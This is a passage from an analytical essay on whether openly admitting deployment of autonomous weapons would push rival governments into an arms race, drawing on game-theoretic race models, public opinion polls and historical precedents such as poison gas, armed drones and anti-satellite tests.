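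The political side of the second premise depends on what happens to the first government to admit deployment. If its allies do not object and its arms exports grow, other governments will conclude that they can do the same without serious consequences. If allies cut off aid or prosecutors open cases, deployment will look riskier than it did before the admission. The premise is therefore partly a prediction about how third countries would react, and those countries have some choice in how they do.

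### Can rivals follow quickly?

The open letter's point about cheap materials supports the third premise. Mako adds that armed forces can update autonomous targeting through software and spread it quickly across their units. An army whose drones already carry cameras and suitable computers may need only new code. If its weapons have an autonomous mode, as some Israeli loitering munitions do, the army needs only to permit crews to use that mode.

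But a commander won't trust software near his own troops just because it found a tank in a demonstration. The army first has to collect pictures of enemy vehicles in mud, snow and camouflage, test the software against an enemy who tries to fool it, and train crews to set sensible limits. Mako also points out that military institutions write rules for hardware, buy it and then maintain it for years, so they cope badly with weapons that change every week. He worries that practice will get ahead of the rules, but in a ministry that insists on following its rules, the same mismatch would cause delay.

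Some countries that lag behind may also choose to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a game-theoretic study of risky technologies, finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or when the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A country in that position would not respond quickly to an admission by the leader.

A government that can follow quickly also has less need to. If it could switch its drones to autonomous mode within a week, it would lose little by waiting to see how the first mover fares. A government has to hurry only if catching up would take years, or if the first mover could do decisive damage in the meantime. The second possibility depends on whether faster decisions win battles, which an admission doesn't settle.

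### Does anything offset the pressure?

The open letter contains some of the best evidence against its own prediction that an arms race is "virtually inevitable". Its signatories pointed out that scientists had supported successful agreements against chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Major powers could have built all of these, and most governments accepted the bans. The signatories wanted a similar ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, so their prediction is best read as describing what would happen without one.

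Copying a weapon also isn't always a good way to counter it. An army facing drones that can't be jammed mainly needs guns, nets and interceptors, which can have a human in the loop. Putting plastic covers around propane tanks, as in Zaporizhzhia, costs far less than building autonomous drones. An armed force may still want autonomous weapons for its own attacks, but then it wants them for the advantage they offer, not because of what its rival did.

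Legal liability, allies' objections, and officers' dislike of weapons they can't call back would also remain reasons for restraint after any admission. The fourth premise is false if it means that nothing would hold governments back. It is defensible only if it means that an admission would add more pressure than these restraints could offset. Nobody seems to have measured the pressure or the restraints, and the balance between them surely differs between a country at war and one at peace.

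### Four ways an admission could spread

Some versions of the argument don't need all four premises in full. An admission could influence other governments in four different ways, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

An admission could lead a rival to follow by showing that the weapon works. This requires that the rival did not already know, and a convincing film of an attack would be more persuasive than a minister's speech. If so, we would expect the early followers to be hostile states with poor intelligence services.

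An admission could weaken a taboo. Governments hold back partly because they expect condemnation, and each open admission makes the next look less exceptional. This could happen even if the governments that follow learn nothing about the technology and are not rivals of the first. A country fighting an insurgency on another continent might feel freer to do the same after a Ukrainian admission, although it has no quarrel with Ukraine. But the effect requires an existing taboo. Hardly anyone objected to Phalanx, so the American statements about it had little taboo to weaken, whereas a government that admitted to autonomous attacks on people would be testing a real one. If enough countries responded with outrage, the taboo could even grow stronger.

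An admission abroad could give officials who already want the weapon an excuse to approve it. A conditional statement like the one in the American targeting doctrine would make this easy. It would also be easy if, as Mako fears, commanders came to see taking people out of the loop as a practical necessity before anyone senior had approved it. Their superiors could then authorise what units were already doing, perhaps within weeks, because the plans and probably the weapons would already exist. But the admission would explain when they decided better than why, since the same officials might otherwise have used a leaked intelligence report or a lost battle as their excuse.

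Finally, an admission could put pressure on allies, who train together, buy each other's equipment and fight under joint commands. If the United States openly let its drones select their own targets, a smaller ally that flies the same drones would have to decide whether to switch the function off, and could hold up a joint operation if it did. Mako, by contrast, warns that highly autonomous American systems could cause friction and legal uncertainty in coalition operations, and he counts compatibility with allies as a reason to keep people in control. The direction of the pressure probably depends on who moves first. A large ally can pull small ones along, while a small one that depends on others for weapons and money is more likely to be asked to stop.

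The order in which countries followed would help historians tell these routes apart. Admissions by distant neutral countries would suggest that the taboo had weakened. If a country with a finished programme suddenly changed its policy, that would suggest it was using the first admission as cover.

### An illustration with five states

An example with invented numbers shows how the taboo route could produce either a chain reaction or none. Openly deploying autonomous weapons is worth 3 to each of five states. It also brings a political penalty, equal to a number specific to each state divided by one plus the number of states already deploying them openly. A state deploys if its penalty is below 3.

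| State | Own figure | States already open | Cost | Deploys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2.67 | Yes |
| D | 11 | 3 | 2.75 | Yes |
| E | 20 | 4 | 4 | No |

Government A would deploy fully autonomous weapons regardless of what the others did. B at first faces a penalty of 5 and holds back, but once A is open about its deployment, the penalty halves and B follows. B's decision leads C to follow, and C's leads D to follow. E has such strict voters or such demanding allies that it holds back even after the other four have gone ahead.

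If B's figure is 7 instead of 5 and everything else stays the same, B's cost after A deploys is 3.5, which is too high for B to follow. The costs for C, D and E are 4, 5.5 and 10, so they don't deploy either. A's admission is the same in both cases, but whether it leads to three more deployments or none depends on whether B's cost is just low enough for B to follow.

A gap further along would also stop the chain, but later. If B's figure is 5 again and C's is 10 instead of 8, only two states admit. But the first admission has the largest effect, because it halves the penalty every state faces for admitting, while the second removes only a third of what remains. Someone trying to prevent a cascade would therefore do better to focus on B than on A, which has already decided, or E, which would not join anyway.

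The example leaves out fear. Each open state might also make the weapons worth 1 more to states that haven't deployed them, because those states feel less safe. B's figure is still 7, but after A's move the weapons are worth 4 to B and the cost is 3.5, so B deploys. All the others then follow, including E. A modest amount of rivalry can therefore restart a chain that the taboo alone would have stopped.

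Two other assumptions make the formula more likely to predict a cascade. It counts every government's admission equally, but if North Korea were the first to admit to autonomous attacks on people, the German government would hardly find the subject less embarrassing, and might find it more so. The formula also treats deploying the weapons and admitting to them as the same thing. If B, C and D already had the weapons in secret, A's admission would set off a run of announcements that looked like an arms race from the outside but added no autonomous weapons to the world.

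### Knowing how close a rival is

Researchers have formally modelled what happens in a race when competitors learn about each other's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) consider teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but they say their model can be applied to other technology races in which finishing first is a large advantage.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better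 than a disaster.

Suppose that two such teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capability exactly, and that one leads by 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.7, the other team can win by choosing anything below 0.3, and it will, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4, since the other team can't go below zero. The leader then wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have chosen complete safety and still won, so teams that know they are close run a high risk of disaster.

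Averaged over all possible leads, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 42% if both teams know both capabilities
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- zero if neither knows even its own.

The risk can be lower when capabilities are public than when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception for cases in which teams dislike each other less and capability matters little. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

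Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the exception is much wider. They kept most of the model, with two states in the race, but allowed for luck. The higher score no longer wins for certain. Instead, the probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

exp(*m*·*k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m*·*k*ᵢ) + exp(*m*·*k*ⱼ)],

where *k* is a state's score and *m* is how decisive the race is. If *m* is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. As *m* grows without limit, we are back to the 2013 model.

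States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners. When a small lead matters a great deal, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck matters more, a state gains little by cutting corners, and public knowledge is safer. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at an *m* of 6. In both models, the race is at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability as when they know only their own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a limiting case, because real states usually have some idea of how to build the technology.

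These results support the argument about admissions less than they might seem to, because every state in the models is already racing and chooses only how careful to be. At most, they suggest that an admission might lead a state already building autonomous weapons to skip some of the testing. They can't show that an admission would bring in a state that had stayed out.

The prize also differs from the one in the models, which have a single winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues had in mind technologies that could suddenly shift the balance of power. Several countries can have autonomous drones at once, and a lead of a few months seldom settles a war when the enemy can recover and study the drones. This suggests a fairly low *m*, in which case knowing more about each other's progress should make the competitors more careful. A failure also usually wouldn't be a disaster for everyone. A drone that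 mistakes a bus for a troop carrier kills the passengers, but it threatens both countries only if it sets off an escalation.

An admission also reveals less than the models assume. A government that says its drones select their own targets has revealed that it has reached that level of autonomy, but not how well the drones work or how many it has. A rival has to guess how large the gap is. It will hurry if it thinks it is just behind, but may not bother if it thinks it can't catch up.

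Another of the paper's results fits autonomous weapons better. In an extended version of the model, the loser's choices also affect the risk, as they would if both sides tested or fielded dangerous weapons. The larger the loser's share in the risk, the less each side spends on safety, because caution reduces a state's own chance of winning while everyone shares the benefit. Both sides field their own autonomous weapons, so this problem would exist whether or not any government admitted to having them.

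### When doubt replaces weapons

The simpler model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) is closer to the claim that an admission brings in new states. Two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, without knowing how inclined the other is to arm. Almost always, each player would be happiest if neither armed, but each would rather arm if it expected the other to.

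In that situation, certainty that the rival has armed is enough to make a peaceful country arm too. But the model assumes this response rather than proves it. The model would apply to autonomous weapons if having them were the best response to a rival that has them, which critics of the second and fourth premises dispute.

Baliga and Sjöström later showed, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), that doubt can sometimes prevent arming. In their model, everybody knows that a big power has advanced weapons, while a small power starts without them. The small power can try to acquire some, at a cost and with no guarantee of success, and can refuse inspections. The big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks, or a hawk, who always does, but the interesting case is an opportunist, who wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed.

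If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power invites attack from opportunists, so it tries to arm. If it can keep the inspectors out, some opportunists will hold back in case it does have weapons. The paper calls this "deterrence by doubt". The small power gets some of the protection of having weapons without buying them, so it is less likely to try to arm.

This only works if countries that have weapons also keep quiet, because otherwise silence would reveal that a country has none. In the model, armed countries keep quiet because the big power suspects that a few small powers are reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists. A country that showed off its arsenal could look like one of them and provoke the attack the arsenal was meant to prevent.

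If this applied to autonomous weapons, a wave of openness could do harm. After one government's admission, journalists and opposition politicians would ask neighbouring governments whether they had such weapons too. Those that truthfully said no would lose the protection of their rivals' doubt, and might then want the weapons. This effect would be indirect, though, and the paper's model doesn't include a country that arms because another has made an announcement. In the model, the big power's weapons are public from the start, and the effect comes from the small power disclosing its own position.

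It also makes several assumptions that don't fit autonomous weapons. It assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, but an inspector who found a drone set to require human approval would not know how it would be set the next week. It assumes that the weapons are strong enough to make an opportunist call off an attack, which is true of nuclear weapons but doubtful for a few hundred drones. And a small power relies on doubt about whether it has the weapons, instead of arming, only when their cost is in a middle range relative to their value in a war and the chance of getting them to work. If they are too expensive, it stays unarmed anyway. If they are cheap, it will very probably arm whether or not anyone can inspect it. Computers for target recognition sell for a few hundred dollars, so autonomous drones are probably cheap in this sense for any army that already flies drones.

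### Publicity and rules that states might abandon

The most direct support for the argument comes from research on international rules, not arms races. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken international rules in two ways, contrary to the common view that exposure always strengthens them. Under the "pessimism mechanism", a government learns that more states break the rule than it had thought, and concludes that breaking it would damage its reputation less. Under the "threat mechanism", it learns that a particular violator endangers it, and breaks the rule in self-defence.

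The pessimism mechanism corresponds to the weakening of a taboo, and the threat mechanism to the fear that restarted the chain in the example above. Pessimism could lead a government to react to a violation on the other side of the world, while the threat mechanism applies only when there is a dangerous neighbour or enemy.

Carnegie and Carson then ask what a state that wants to protect the rule should do when it alone discovers a violation. In their model, it keeps the secret if pressure won't make the violator stop and other states would respond by breaking the rule too. Otherwise, it publicises the violation. They compared this with American decisions about other countries' nuclear programmes and found five cases, including Israel's and Pakistan's, in which the United States expected both problems and concealed what it knew. Henry Kissinger gave similar reasoning about Israel in 1969: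 "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

In his remark, Kissinger came close to claiming that admitting to a weapon matters more than having it. American officials feared that a known Israeli arsenal would push Arab governments to seek their own weapons or a Soviet nuclear guarantee, and would make countries further away less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. They accepted that rumours would spread, but wanted to keep the arsenal from becoming an established fact that other governments had to respond to.

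The theory assumes a rule that most states accept, a powerful state that wants to enforce it, and other states that can't see the violation for themselves. Autonomous weapons meet these conditions only in part. No treaty forbids them, so a government that admits to one hasn't broken a specific ban, although it may have gone against a widespread feeling that machines shouldn't choose to kill people. There is also no obvious enforcer. The United States filled that role for nuclear weapons, but it has autonomous weapons of its own.

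Even without a treaty, an admission can make governments pessimistic about compliance, as long as they previously believed others were complying. Carnegie and Carson point out that when states know violations may be hidden, they begin to suspect them everywhere, which weakens the rule even if nobody admits to breaking it. An admission would therefore do the most damage among governments that still think most others are holding back.

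The Israeli arrangement also depended on the violator agreeing not to test or announce its weapons. A state that uses autonomous drones in a war can still decline to announce them, but it cannot avoid testing them, because every attack is a test and the enemy may collect the wreckage.

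## What surveys and earlier weapons show about following a first mover

No government has admitted to an autonomous attack on people, so nobody has seen how rivals would react. The closest evidence comes from surveys that ask people what their country should do if others have autonomous weapons, and from earlier weapons that one state used or tested before others did.

### Horowitz's 2016 experiment

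Michael Horowitz, who later led the Pentagon's revision of Directive 3000.09, published a study of American attitudes in *Research & Politics* in 2016. It included two survey experiments, one about developing autonomous weapons and one about using them. Some respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not. A comparison group received none of this information.

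Carpenter (2016) reports in *How not to measure the public conscience* that 48% of the comparison group opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% weren't sure. Respondents who read that others were developing the weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. Horowitz put this more strongly in a lecture, saying that moral qualms go away once people hear that adversaries already have the technology (The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

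That is probably an exaggeration. Carpenter points out that half of the respondents stayed opposed even when the survey presented the weapons as necessary and effective. That share is no lower than the 48% in the comparison group, so the two figures presumably measure different things, but opposition that high hardly suggests that the qualms had gone. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country.

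Political scientist Charli Carpenter had found in a 2013 survey that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. She objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz's survey conditions all favoured the weapons. No respondents read about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that her survey had already established the opposition, and that he wanted to know whether it would persist when people read favourable information. He added that most people know little about the subject, so their opinions depend heavily on how politicians present it.

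Carpenter's first objection matters more for measuring the public's conscience than for predicting the effect of an admission, because a rival's admission would itself be leading information. Her second objection matters more for that prediction, because a real admission might come with photographs of the dead and a dispute about whether they were soldiers, and Horowitz's respondents saw nothing like this.

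### Polls from 2025 and 2026

A spring 2025 Gallup poll suggests how much public support can shift when other countries move first. Of 3,128 American adults, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Strong support roughly doubled, to 25% (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Despite that headline, the question seems to have been about other nations in general, not China specifically. Gallup doesn't describe the poll as a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both questions, some may have changed their answer because the second question gave them a reason to.

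*AI on the Battlefield*, a study of 2,500 Americans, concludes that security concerns can override opposition to taboo weapons. In its experiment, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Security concerns explain the effect of rivals, but few Americans would feel threatened by an ally's weapons. If news about allies also raises support, part of the effect probably comes from the weapons seeming more normal, which is closer to a weakening taboo than to fear.

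The same study found that foreign competition did not change people's support for international limits. That fits the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,202 American adults after giving them arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Most found it convincing that limits could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons, yet 74% wanted the treaty, down from 81% a year earlier. Many Americans evidently want their government both to keep up with rivals and to negotiate a ban.

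Survey respondents also distinguish between developing a weapon and deploying it. In a February 2026 poll by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, while 49% wanted research without deployment. The Gallup question was about development, so the 53% doesn't show how many people would want their own army to deploy the weapons after a rival did.

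Information about performance also affects opinion. *Algorithmic Aversion* asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for an attack on insurgents. Support for the autonomous drone rose sharply when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarises a later, related experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to the risk of error, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. A first mover that could show its drones made few mistakes might therefore persuade even foreign voters who don't feel threatened by it.

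Outside the United States, there is less evidence about rivals. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and Finland. Of six military uses of AI, a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The survey described a defensive system, so respondents would probably have rated an offensive one lower.

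Two of the survey's results are relevant to whether fear drives support for military AI. People who thought AI riskier were slightly more in favour of military AI, possibly because they expected other countries to build it anyway. But people with more confidence in international rules were also more in favour, and the researchers had expected the opposite if insecurity was the cause. The survey didn't vary what respondents believed about rivals, so it can't establish whether fear drives support.

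### From voters to governments

A government can introduce autonomous weapons without asking voters, and it often knows things about a rival that they don't. Polls are therefore better evidence of what voters would tolerate than of what a government will do, and that tolerance may change. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) notes that a plurality of Democrats eventually backed the Biden administration's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, while most Republicans opposed it. Voters seem partly to have followed their party's leaders, as one would expect from Horowitz's reply.

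Officials do pay some attention to the public, though. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked British members of parliament, and British and American government employees, to imagine advising their leader in a crisis. Some participants read that a large majority of the public supported a nuclear strike. Reading this made them more willing to support a strike when the enemy had used chemical weapons. When the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon, it had a significant effect only on the British government employees.

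If the same is true of autonomous weapons, public opposition would restrain a potential first mover more than a follower. But deciding to launch a nuclear weapon in a crisis is very different from deciding to buy drones over several years, and a nuclear strike is a far greater provocation than a minister's announcement.

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that those who believed other countries' adoption would compel the United States to follow also tended to trust military AI more (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). This is only a correlation. Fear of falling behind might increase trust, or officers who already trust the technology might be more likely to believe in a race. He also found that officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it,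 and he suspects that they feel obliged to accept it. Nobody seems to have tested how officers or ministers respond to news that a rival has openly fielded an autonomous weapon.

### Poison gas, 1915

On 22 April 1915 German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Both sides had already tried irritant gases, but this was the first large attack with a lethal one. The attack could not stay secret, and Germany defended it by arguing that an 1899 declaration banned only projectiles that spread gas, not cylinders.

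After Germany used chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, told the House of Lords in May that the Allies would have to use similar methods. Britain released chlorine at Loos on 25 September, and some of it drifted back over British trenches. France, Austria-Hungary and Russia had all used lethal gas by the end of 1916.

The Allies' adoption of gas after Germany used it is the strongest example of rapid imitation. They copied it because they had seen gas empty several kilometres of trench. They were already at war with Germany and had chemical industries that could make chlorine. Germany's legal defence had little influence on their decision.

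Openness later helped to restrain the use of gas. In the Second World War, Churchill and Roosevelt publicly warned that they would retaliate with gas if the Axis used it, and Germany largely kept gas off the battlefield even though it had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. The warnings weren't the only reason, since gas also slows the army that uses it. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate. This suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered more than the 1925 ban on using gas.

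Wide early use of gas did not make it permanently acceptable either. In a 2023 experiment with 1,046 Americans, Allison and colleagues found that participants preferred conventional strikes to chemical ones even when expected casualties were the same.

### Armed drones

The United States first fired missiles from drones in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. In 2004 the CIA began a campaign of drone strikes in Pakistan. The US government officially refused to discuss the campaign for years, although newspapers reported on it constantly. On 30 April 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, acknowledged in a speech that the United States used drones for targeted strikes.

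The long gap between use and acknowledgement makes it easier to see whether other countries followed the use or the acknowledgement. Britain was firing missiles from drones by 2008. Israel had also used armed drones before Brennan's speech, though its military censor didn't let the Israeli press say so until 2022. Pakistan and Iraq carried out their first drone strikes in 2015, and Nigeria in early 2016.

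Supply explains the later dates better than a delayed response to the American admission, though they would fit either. The United States had refused to sell armed drones to almost any country except Britain. China then began selling them more freely, and Iraq and Nigeria used Chinese models. Türkiye, which had failed to buy armed drones from the United States, built its own. Many more countries wanted the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 after Azerbaijan used it successfully against Armenian forces in 2020. Performance and availability seem to have mattered far more than Brennan's statements.

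His speech may still have helped other governments justify their strikes by giving them an American precedent to cite. It also made it easier to hold the United States to rules. The Obama administration adopted limits on strikes outside war zones in 2013 and published an estimate of civilian deaths in 2016. Independent groups thought the estimate much too low, but they now had an official figure to dispute. This gain was easy to reverse, and in 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement to publish such figures each year.

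### Anti-satellite tests

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. It confirmed the test only after American officials made it public. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failing spy satellites, after announcing the plan and citing the danger from the satellite's fuel tank. India destroyed a satellite in March 2019, and its prime minister announced the success on television the same day. Russia destroyed one in November 2021, forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, and confirmed it a day later.

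India is the best candidate for imitation, because its defence scientists began to speak of an anti-satellite capability after China's 2007 test, although India took 12 years to carry out its own. The American and Russian cases are weaker, because China looks like the first mover only if tests before 2007 are left out. The United States had already destroyed a satellite in 1985, and the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons from the 1960s.

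Other countries could track the debris from these tests, so they would have known about them without an admission. Openness did matter for the promises that followed. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others made the same promise within months, and more than 30 states had joined by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on states to make this promise.

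The pledge shows that governments also copy restraint. But none of the states that joined the United States had ever destroyed a satellite, so they gave up little. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The United States also gave up little, since it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and debris endangers its satellites more than those of most other countries.

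### Israel's silence

Israel probably had its first usable nuclear weapon by the 1967 war and has never confirmed having any. Kissinger favoured silence partly to keep Arab governments from seeking their own bomb. Egypt, the most powerful of Israel's neighbours, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1981.

Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear programmes despite Israel's silence about its own, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. These governments also had reasons other than Israel, such as Iraq's rivalry with Iran. We can't know whether more countries would have tried if Israel had spoken openly, or whether Egypt would still have held back because of the cost and its ties with Washington.

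In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona. After that, few people seriously doubted that Israel had a nuclear arsenal, but no neighbour seems to have changed its policy because of the story. This suggests that official silence can reduce the pressure on neighbours to respond, even after the secret is out. But they may also not have reacted because their intelligence services had long known about the arsenal and learned nothing new from the newspaper.

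When India ended such silence in 1998, Pakistan soon followed. India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan held its own on 28 May, 17 days after the first. Both had been able to build weapons for years. Pakistan could respond so fast because it had already prepared, and its government faced loud demands at home to respond. This is probably the best historical support for the claim that openness makes rivals follow, though a test, unlike an admission alone, also demonstrates that a weapon works.

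### The four cases compared

| Case | Was the first move open? | Who followed, and how soon? | Main cause: admission or performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1915 | Yes, the attack was unmistakable | Britain in 5 months; France, Austria-Hungary and Russia by the end of 1916 | Performance, and fear of being without it |
| Armed drones, 2001 | Partly; the US acknowledged its wider campaign in 2012 | Britain by 2008; Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria in 2015–16 | Performance and supply |
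| Anti-satellite tests, 2007 | China confirmed its test after others revealed it | The US in 13 months, India in 12 years, Russia in almost 15 | Mostly neither for the US and Russia; China's demonstration for India |
| Israel's nuclear weapons, about 1967 | No, and still not | Iraq, Libya and Syria tried, over decades, and failed | Not an admission, since there was none |

Gas is the clearest case of states imitating a first mover, and armed drones show the same pattern with a longer delay. Neither case shows that an admission caused the imitation. Openness itself seems to have encouraged states in some cases and restrained them in others. It pushed Pakistan to test nuclear weapons, but it also helped deter gas attacks in the Second World War and let the American pledge on satellites attract other countries.

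The outcomes may have differed because the governments disclosed different things. India displayed a weapon that its neighbour felt obliged to match. Churchill and Roosevelt announced a response that depended on what the enemy did, and in 2022 the United States announced a limit on itself. A government could do all of these with autonomous weapons, so the effect of admitting to them would depend partly on whether the admission came with limits.

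### The weapons nobody copied

Famous cases make it seem that rivals follow more often than they do, because people remember the weapons that spread. Suppose states openly introduced 20 new weapons and rivals copied five, or 25%. If historians discuss all five but only three of the other 15, their readers will see five copied weapons out of eight and conclude that rivals copied more than 60%.

A largely forgotten Soviet missile of the late 1960s could send a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit and approach the United States from the south, where American radars were few. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, described it to the press in 1967. The United States had already considered the idea and rejected it as less accurate than ordinary missiles, and it stuck to that decision. Harpy is a milder example, with few successful imitators for decades.

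Restraint is also harder to document than imitation. Missile tests make the news, but when a government considers a weapon and rejects it, the only record may be a file in a closed archive. The four cases show that rapid imitation, slow imitation and restraint are all possible, but we can't use them to estimate how likely each is.

### What is different about autonomous weapons

Gas and armed drones are better precedents for autonomous weapons than anti-satellite missiles or nuclear weapons because of their cost. Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and nuclear programmes take years and a great deal of money, so most governments could not have followed a first mover. Far more could afford an autonomous drone. As with armed drones, countries that can't build one could buy it, and whether exporters agree to sell could matter more than whether the first mover admits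 to having the weapon.

Countries whose weapons already have an autonomous mode could follow even faster than Britain did in 1915. They resemble Pakistan in 1998, which had the capability and needed only a reason to display it. Software is also easier to withdraw than an arsenal, because an army that dislikes the results can switch the mode off and keep the drones.

The biggest difference from these earlier weapons is that outsiders can see little of autonomous ones. Soldiers at Ypres saw the gas, and radars tracked the debris from every destroyed satellite, so rivals could judge those weapons without an official admission. An admission would tell them more about autonomous weapons than it did about gas or anti-satellite weapons, and could have a larger effect than those cases suggest.

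A promise of restraint would be harder to believe for the same reason. Other states would know within hours if a country broke the satellite pledge, but an army's enemies might never find out that it had switched its drones to autonomous mode after promising not to.

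## The argument that faster decisions win

A government may want autonomous weapons whatever its rivals have admitted to, if those weapons win battles. The usual reason for thinking that they do is speed, because software can pick a target before a person has finished looking at the picture. To get from there to an arms race, four things have to be true:

1. Human approval is the slow step in an attack.
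2. Removing it makes the whole attack much faster.
3. The gain outweighs any errors that follow.
4. Rivals must therefore do the same or lose.

A recent opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, makes most of this argument. AI tools can cut the time needed to notice and interpret an event to almost nothing, but as long as a person makes the decision, "the cycle runs at human speed". An enemy who leaves the decision to a machine would be orders of magnitude faster.

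The piece makes this claim about only one class of decisions and starts with cyber attacks, where lives are less directly at stake. By one industry tracker's count, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for weapons, where the speed of an attack also depends on how fast the weapon flies.

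### Boyd, Work and the battlefield singularity

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Military writers call it the OODA loop. Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, where American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15 although the MiG climbed faster. He thought the F-86's bubble canopy and powered controls helped because they let its pilot see more and switch manoeuvres sooner. A pilot who completes each cycle first leaves his opponent responding to a situation that has already changed.

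A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, took this idea much further, predicting that the side with many autonomous systems and a faster decision cycle would have "an overwhelming advantage". But Boyd gave most weight to orientation, or making sense of what is happening, and a force that misunderstands the situation will only make mistakes sooner by acting quickly.

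Robert Work, deputy defence secretary under President Obama, said that the United States would give machines authority only over "things that go faster than human reaction time", according to Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He worried that authoritarian rivals might delegate more, because autonomous weapons would keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. Inverse's *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia* gives a similar reason, that such regimes see people who think independently as weak links.

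Work's warning was therefore about distrust as much as speed. A dictator might prefer a slow machine that obeys to a quick officer who might disobey. Work also became less certain. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying, "We don’t know how authoritarian countries will view this."

The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) reported that some Chinese military thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". Both are forecasts by strategists, and the Chinese writers also saw a need for people and machines to work together.

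Chinese companies are building equipment for faster combat. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a military exercise in which a system from the arms maker Norinco sent out drones, modelled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, drew up strike plans and distributed firing information. A system could do all this with or without an officer approving each strike, so the exercise isn't evidence that China has removed that approval.

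### Forty drones in two minutes

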